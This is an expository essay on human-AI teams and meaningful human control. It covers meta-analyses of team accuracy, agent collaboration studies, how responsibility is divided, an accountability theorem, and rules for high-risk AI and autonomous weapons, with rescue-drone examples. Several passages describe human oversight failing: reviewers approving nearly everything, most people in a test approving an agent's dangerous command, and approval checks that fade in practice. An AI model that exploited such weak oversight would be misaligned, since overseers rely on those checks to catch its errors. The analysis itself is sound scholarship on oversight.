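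A team can exploit its members' different mistakes simply by collecting their judgments separately and combining them with a formula. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI made different errors, which partly cancelled out. In the drone example, the operator would label a picture before seeing the software's label. This takes longer than approving a suggestion, so a busy service could probably do it only for doubtful pictures.

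### What 106 experiments found

In most working arrangements, people see the machine's answer first and then decide. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, the AI alone and both together. It expressed 370 results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the team did better.

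| Team compared with | Tasks | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of person and AI | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of person and AI | Choosing among options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of person and AI | Creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of person and AI | People were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
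| The better of person and AI | The AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, the AI helped people, but the team did worse than its better member alone. Teams did relatively well at creative tasks such as writing, although only 34 results came from such tasks and the gain could be due to chance. Results differed most between tasks that people did better than the AI and tasks that the AI did better than people.

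One of the papers in the analysis shows this difference clearly, because it used the same procedure for several tasks and an AI that was 73% accurate at each. At identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the team was 90% accurate. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the team was 69% accurate, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. This seems plausible, since someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging whether the AI is wrong.

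Neither explanations of the AI's answers nor information about its confidence made a significant difference on average, although the field had put much of its effort into both.

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The analysis therefore mostly covers AI advice and offers little evidence about teams that divide the work. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI beforehand. Their average effect was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss or a large gain.

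### Objections to the average

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reviewed all 74 papers behind the analysis. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback.

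The results with feedback were somewhat better (0.12, compared with −0.17 without it), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than their better member by 0.31. With both, they did better by 0.30 on average, although this came from only 24 results and the plausible range included a small loss. It makes sense that an explanation would be more useful to someone who can find out whether such explanations tend to be right.

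None of the studies assigned some people to receive feedback and others to go without, so something else about the ten papers could explain the difference. Feedback is also scarce in some jobs. A drone operator may learn within minutes that a packet landed beside a tarpaulin instead of a survivor, but won't hear about a survivor whose drop they refused. With only this feedback, an operator could become too cautious about approving drops and never find out that some refusals were mistakes.

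There are other reasons to be careful with the figure of −0.23. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they restricted their analysis to studies from 2022 and 2023. The analysis also left out tasks that neither a person nor a machine can do alone, where a team is most obviously useful. Choosing the better member after seeing the scores may slightly overstate that member's ability, since part of its lead could be luck. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular team.

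Another objection is that beating the better member is the wrong standard where the law or common sense rules out letting the machine work alone. If a doctor has to sign every diagnosis, the hospital needs to know whether the AI helps the doctor, which is a good reason to also report augmentation (whether the team does better than the human alone). But unless the hospital also tests the AI alone, it cannot know how much accuracy it loses by having a doctor sign every diagnosis.

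### The same result with newer AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was an older kind that classified things or made predictions. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*), using AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the numbers from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever member did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. When the researchers removed experiments with unusual results, the gap between teams and the better member shrank to 0.20.

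The difference between −0.23 and −0.35 doesn't show that teams are getting worse. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, and the studies differ in many ways besides the AI. Still, the formula for the team's accuracy gives a reason to expect this sort of loss to persist when people review a machine's answers, because a better machine leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to overturn.

Teams that divided the work did better than those that didn't, whether they were compared with people alone or with the team's better member. This fits the idea behind interdependence design. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experimenters may have divided the work mainly in tasks that were easy to divide.

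The automated method adds some risk of error. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about which full papers to include. It also checked the numbers for 30 papers and found no errors. The update covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so it probably provides little evidence about the agents people were using by late 2026.

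### Agents that share the work

An agent can edit a shared document with its human partner as well as give advice. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make online advertisements with either another person or an agent, without telling them which. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement.

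People with an agent each submitted 50% more advertisements in the 40 minutes than people working in pairs, though a pair still made about a third more in total than one person with an agent. Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, but their images 0.14 points lower. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team did about equally well overall. The advertisements made with agents also resembled each other more, which could be a drawback for a company that wants a distinctive campaign.

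People with an agent sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, so they wrote less and directed more. Those who kept their messages to the task did better than those who chatted, whereas between two people, friendly conversation went with higher output. This gives some support for treating machines as tools, but Ju and Aral did not assign people to chat or not, and the chattier participants may have differed in other ways.

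The experiment can't show whether a human-machine team does better than either member alone, because no person or agent worked alone. Agents may also have caught up with people at choosing images since the experiment took place in October 2024. If so, the division of work that made sense then, with the agent writing and the person choosing the image, may be out of date.

Adding partners does not necessarily help. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions in which agents and simulated people analysed data together. Extra collaborators could lower performance when nothing coordinated them. Results improved, most clearly in teams with three simulated people, when the group had a shared memory and a designated member had to approve certain actions. Part of the benefit seems to have come from sending each question to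 the member with the right expertise. Approval could help much less in an office, because real people get bored and simulated approvers do not. In Anthropic's test, most of the real people approved a dangerous command.

Google has tried an agent in real offices. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The agent had its own account, read the team's chats and documents, and could act without a request, for example by filing a bug report or scheduling a meeting after reading a discussion. In interviews with 17 users, the researchers found that it was technically able to do such jobs but often missed the team's unwritten rules. For example, an experienced colleague knows that "we should meet about this" is sometimes a polite way to end an argument.

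Some of the people who built the agent also co-wrote the paper, although a separate group ran and analysed the interviews. The study did not measure whether the teams got more done, so it can't show whether the agent was worth having. It does suggest that accuracy tests miss an agent's ability to know when a team wants help. The users felt that the agent should gradually earn its freedom to act.

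## Who should hold authority, and who answers for the outcome?

A drone announces that it will drop a packet in 30 seconds unless the operator cancels. The operator is still checking a picture from another drone when the time runs out, and the packet breaks a survivor's arm. Under the rescue service's rules, the operator answers for every drop. The operator was able and allowed to cancel this one, but had no time to find out that it was unsafe.

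### When responsibility goes to the wrong person

Engineers who worked on highly automated cars separated four things that the service's rules don't distinguish: ability, authority, control and responsibility. *Ability* includes skill and resources such as time and tools. *Control* means influencing what happens, which takes more than permission. Someone assigns responsibility beforehand, and others judge it afterwards.

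They proposed that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. In the case of the broken arm, the service followed the first half of this rule but not the second.

| | Operator | Drone | Manager who set the 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Could not check the picture in time | Could drop the packet but not recognise the danger | Could have allowed more time |
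| Authority | Could cancel the drop | Could drop unless the operator cancelled | Could set the limit |
| Control | None in practice | Released the packet | Shaped the outcome in advance |
| Responsibility under the service's rules | All of it | None | None |

More training would not have helped, because no operator can examine two pictures at once. The service could give operators more time, or it could make the manager answer for drops that nobody had time to check. If it does neither, the operator takes the blame for a fault in the design and becomes a *moral crumple zone*, named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the term with a car that suddenly hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver.

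Permission to control a machine is also different from permission to change who controls it. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated driving, the car could usually only suggest such a change. It could take more control by itself in an emergency that called for braking, or if the driver ignored repeated alarms. When it handed control back, it kept driving until it detected clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel and pressure on a pedal. If the driver never responded, the car stopped safely. This kept the driver and the car from each acting as if the other were in control. A drone could follow the same rule by hovering until it receives the operator's first steering command.

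The engineers knowingly broke their own rule in one respect. Drivers could override the car even in an emergency that developed too fast for a person to handle, because the law at the time required it. Drivers therefore had authority in emergencies where they lacked the ability to use it.

### Responding to reasons

The requirement of *meaningful human control* came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) says its purpose is to avoid responsibility gaps, in which no moral agent is responsible for what a machine does. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues connect such control to ability, authority and responsibility.

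Having a person in the loop is not enough to meet the requirement. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on has some influence over the machine, but may lack the information or the options to use that influence well. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) therefore proposes two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. It is adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in the street who needs help and recognise a good reason to go out, but be unable to act on it because of the fear. A machine's actions can also be disconnected from the relevant reasons, even if it usually gets good results.

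Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well because it had learned to detect snow, and most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. To satisfy the tracking condition, a system must respond correctly both in the cases it meets and in a good range of cases it could have met. A drone that recognised survivors by their orange life jackets might pass every test in which the volunteers wore one, but miss a man in a grey coat.

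The reasons can belong to designers, lawmakers or commanders as well as the operator, so a drone that rejects an operator's order to drop near power lines may still be under meaningful human control if it follows the service's safety policy. Any of these people may have bad reasons. A weapon that carries out a criminal order could satisfy both conditions for meaningful human control, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard such control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

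It remains unclear whose reasons are "relevant". If the operator wants to supply the nearest people first and the service wants to supply children first, someone must decide whose reasons count before anyone can test whether the drone tracks those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition may still disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

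### Tracing an outcome to a person

The *tracing* condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understood the system. Drunk drivers may be unable to control their cars when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to outcomes that involve several people and a machine.

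They consider a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the default is to let the system act. If it then does something the pilot could have foreseen and cannot correct, the pilot may be responsible for failing to check it before the flight. But pilots must rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check. If one of them did the job badly, that person may be responsible. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible for users.

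For the broken arm, an investigator would ask who knew that checking a picture takes about 20 seconds and that two announcements can arrive together. If the manager knew both and still chose a limit of 30 seconds, the manager is responsible for the outcome. Responsibility is harder to assign if the operators knew how long a check takes, the supplier knew how often announcements overlap, and nobody put the two facts together and saw the danger. The service can prevent this only by requiring one person to find out both facts before the first flight.

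The two conditions can lead to different conclusions about the same accident. In the 2018 Uber crash, the software failed the tracking condition because it made no allowance for jaywalkers. The tracing condition is much easier to satisfy, because people at Uber knew about jaywalkers and had chosen to rely on an operator in emergencies.

### Deciding in advance

Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that people should make all the moral decisions, and machines should only carry them out. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as life, safety or privacy. A person can exercise *prior control*, by deciding before the moral problem arises, or *real-time control*, by deciding while it is happening.

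Making a decision is hard to separate from carrying it out, as three naval weapons show. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that a person made at launch. An intelligent mine explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship, so a person has chosen the type of ship but not the particular one. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat decides even more for itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues see no clear boundary between deciding and carrying out, and leave it to experts to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

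Circumstances can also change between the decision and the act. Suppose an operator sees a family at one end of a flat roof in a picture and approves dropping a packet at the other end. During the drone's four-minute flight, a boat crew arrives and starts lifting an injured man onto the spot where the packet will land.

If the drone just flies to the approved spot and releases the packet, it makes no moral decision and meets the demand of van Diggelen and colleagues, but it also hits the injured man. The operator chose that spot because it was empty, and the drone did not respond when that changed, so it fails the tracking condition.

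Now suppose the drone checks the spot before release and holds the packet if it detects a person within five metres. This is clearly better, but the drone now has to judge whether a shape is a person, and its judgment affects someone's safety. If we say that the drone only applies the operator's earlier decision that no packet should fall on anyone, we could say the same of the unmanned vessel, whose commander decided in advance to attack threats. Van Diggelen and colleagues' stricter definition rules out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, so it would seem to exclude the check.

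So a ban on moral decisions by machines can conflict with the requirement that they respond to human reasons. The ban is also too broad. It would cover a drone's choice of which street to search first, because that choice affects who gets help first, yet making such choices is a large part of what makes the drone useful.

A more practical approach is to limit how long an approval lasts. If there is a 2% chance each minute that something important changes on a roof, an approval has about a 4% chance of being out of date after two minutes and about a 45% chance after 30 minutes (1 − 0.98³⁰). The service could let an approval lapse after two minutes and have the drone send a new picture. The drone could also be allowed to hold back a packet but not to choose a new spot. Holding back a packet can cause harm, since someone may need the medicine in it, so the drone should report the decision at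 once. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend a similar mixture, in which people make as many moral decisions as possible beforehand, when they have time to think, and use real-time control for late changes.

### A theorem about blame

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. This challenges what has seemed true so far, that people can find someone who should answer for each outcome if they look hard enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe a machine's autonomy with four numbers, each between 0 and 1.

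- *Epistemic autonomy* is how far the machine's beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. It equals 1 − *I*/*H*, where *H* measures the uncertainty in the machine's beliefs and *I* measures how much of it one could remove by knowing the supervisor's beliefs.
- *Executive autonomy* is the probability that the machine acts outside the set of actions its supervisor would approve.
- *Evaluative autonomy* is how far its valuation of outcomes differs from the supervisor's, as a share of the largest possible difference.
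- *Social autonomy* is, roughly, the share of its messages to others that it starts without direction from a person.

Only the first two affect the theorem. Their product is the machine's compound autonomy, so a drone with epistemic autonomy of 0.8 and executive autonomy of 0.5 has a compound autonomy of 0.4.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that contains at least one person and one machine. For example, a drone's labels influence what its operator corrects, and the corrections influence the drone's next labels. Each machine must behave like a mixture of two policies, one that follows human wishes and one of its own, and the loop must settle into a stable result. Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four requirements for dividing responsibility.

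1. *Attributability*: only those whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
2. *Foreseeability*: nobody's share can be larger than the probability that they could have assigned to this type of outcome, given what they did and knew.
3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one share must be more than trivial.
4. *Completeness*: the shares must add up to 1.

The proof is short once one accepts a preliminary result about prediction. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any machine in the loop. Some outcomes depend only on how the members of the loop affect each other, and because part of the machines' behaviour is hidden, no member can predict such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability requirement, no member's share can be above 1 − Λ either. If the loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible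 if

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

In a loop of three, the limit on Λ is about 0.67. Tibebu and Shemtaga's hypothetical group of traders and trading programs has a Λ of 0.621, so the three members of its smallest loop can each take a share of up to 0.379. Their total of 1.137 is just enough to cover all of the responsibility. If Λ rises to 0.7, each can take at most 0.3, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Extra audits would not change this. Better explanations of what the machines are doing could, but only by making the machines more predictable and so lowering their epistemic autonomy.

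A critic should reject the foreseeability requirement. Suppose a manager sets a simple drone to drop a heavy packet at noon, knowing there is a one-in-six chance someone will be standing underneath. The packet injures someone. The manager could have predicted the injury with a probability of only 1/6, so the manager's share of the responsibility can be at most 1/6. If nobody else affected the outcome, nobody is responsible for the other 5/6. But most people would hold the manager fully responsible for taking such a risk. The requirement also has the strange result that the less likely a known danger is, the less responsibility anyone can bear for it.

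Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the requirement partly by citing a principle of negligence law, that liability should rise with the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that probability is different from how likely the harm was beforehand. After the accident, it is certain that the manager's choice caused the injury, even if the injury had been unlikely.

The example contains no autonomous machine and no feedback loop, so the requirements can conflict without either. The example also undermines the claim that an acceptable division always exists below the limit. Tibebu and Shemtaga reach that conclusion by assuming that the contributors' predictions add up to at least 1, but in the manager's case they add up to 1/6.

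Another problem is that an acceptable division of responsibility can assign shares to machines as well as people. If only one member of the traders' loop is human, that person can take at most 37.9% of the responsibility and the programs must take the rest, but a court could do little with a finding that software was 62% to blame.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also treat feedback oddly. They consider a group governable at any level of autonomy if it has no mixed loop, and they suggest designing agents that do not adapt to a reviewer's response while a decision is in progress. On their account, it would then be easier to hold someone accountable for a drone that ignored its operator's corrections than for one that responded to them, which is close to the opposite of the tracking condition.

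Tibebu and Shemtaga also consider weaker requirements. If society accepts that a tenth of the responsibility may go unassigned, the limit for a loop of three rises from 0.67 to 0.70. If it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, the impossibility disappears. When a harm can't be divided among several defendants, courts can already hold each of them liable for all of it. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which confirmed that the model is internally consistent, but they had no measurements from real groups.

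The theorem is still useful as a warning about one way of assigning blame. If a service blamed each person in proportion to what that person could predict, less predictable machines would leave more of the blame with nobody. The service could avoid this by making people answer for choosing to use a machine whose behaviour they could not predict.

### What the rules require

Laws and military rules can require that a person have some role in a machine's decisions, or that the person be able to perform that role well. The second requirement matters because people often approve dangerous actions that a machine proposes.

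Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Software that ranks flooded roofs by urgency for boat crews would probably count too, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that set priorities for emergency services. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law therefore requires both ability and authority, as the car engineers did.

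The Act prescribes the human role in more detail for systems that identify people from a distance by their face or another physical feature. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. In the flight-simulator experiments, a second crew member did not significantly reduce errors, but those crews worked together. Separate checks could work better if the second person does not know what the first decided.

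The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. Lawmakers adopted it in 2024, and most of its rules for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and emergency dispatch.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, so a commander may exercise judgment by choosing when, where and against what to use the weapon. Some of the directive's conditions make this judgment more effective, including realistic testing, training, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. A weapon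 must also finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, which makes it easier to trace a decision to someone.

No international treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers weapons such as mines and incendiary devices, agreed to let a group of experts draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. They did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, and opposition from countries including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The campaign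 group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference's Swiss president defended the compromise as a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules.

The experts have been working on a draft for some years. The December 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is compatible with very different policies. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair asked members whether the phrase allows people to exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate says the group's final report should not be read as requiring constant direct human control.

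The draft has become weaker on some points. A November 2024 version would have banned the use of weapons that operate without such control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects that the later text requires human control but does not make clear that a weapon without it is forbidden. It also objects to the removal of a clause that would have required states to ensure that a weapon's effects are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for it. That clause came close to the tracing condition. Without it, a state could name a responsible commander who had no way to know what the weapon would do.

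The draft recognizes that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed this in a statement to the experts in March, but added that responsibility means little without meaningful control.

| | Is a human role required? | Must the role be effective? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems outside the military | Yes, through design, and through the competence and authority of the people in charge |
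| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, but not approval of each target | Partly, through testing, training, usable controls and limits on time and area |
| Geneva draft of December 2025 | Yes, in a form that depends on the context | Partly, through criteria for judgment and control, though the experts removed the clause on predictability |

The European rule goes furthest, but it describes what overseers must be able to do and sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A company could give its reviewers a clear screen, a stop button and a course on automation bias, and they could still approve nearly everything. A regulator would have to require a test with planted errors to find out whether the oversight was effective.

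### Whether people should always have the last word

Some people think humans should make certain decisions, no matter how well machines could make them. One objection to autonomous weapons that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list is that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. The Holy See has taken this position. The appeal of this view is easier to see in court, where someone accused of a crime may reasonably want a judge who can listen to them and understand what a prison sentence means, even if a program would reach the correct verdict slightly more often.

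How much harm this view would cause depends on how accurate the machines are. If people misidentified five targets in 100 and a machine misidentified two, keeping the decision with people would mean three more mistaken attacks, and those who hold the view would have to accept the resulting deaths. They could reply that societies already refuse some efficient practices, such as torture, because they consider them wrong in themselves.

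They also have to say which decision a person must make. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the path from the political choice of war to a single attack into 24 stages. A commander who chooses the area, the hour and the type of target has made several of the decisions that determine who dies. If those decisions are enough, the principle permits many weapons that its supporters want to ban. Requiring a person to choose each target would exclude many defences against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for anyone to make a real choice.

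Others think that authority should go to whichever of the human or the machine decides better in the situation. Inagaki and Sheridan dispute the common rule that a human must have final authority over automation, arguing that human capabilities are limited and that whether the rule is correct depends on the context. Few passengers would want emergency braking to wait for the driver's approval. Letting a driver override the automation can also do harm, since a driver who panics may cancel a manoeuvre that would have saved them.

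This view is hard to apply because someone has to establish whether the operator or the drone decides better, and on what measure. A drone may place more packets accurately than an operator but do worse on the rare roofs where a mistake would kill someone. The answer can also change within minutes as the light fades, so authority would have to move back and forth, and every handover carries risks. Inagaki and Sheridan also recognise that authority is linked to responsibility, and a drone with final authority over its drops cannot explain a mistake to an injured survivor's family or pay compensation.

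But a person can answer for having given a machine that authority. Suppose the manager has test results showing that the drones do better than operators in daylight, sets the limits accordingly, and accepts responsibility for drops within them. Then whichever decides better makes each decision, and someone who understood the system is responsible for every outcome. For packet drops, this should satisfy most people on both sides.

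Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can remain responsible for decisions they delegate to a machine, which answers the worry that nobody would be to blame. Their argument would not satisfy those who object in principle to machines deciding whom to kill, because someone who thinks such a decision wrongs the person killed will still object when a commander has accepted all the blame.
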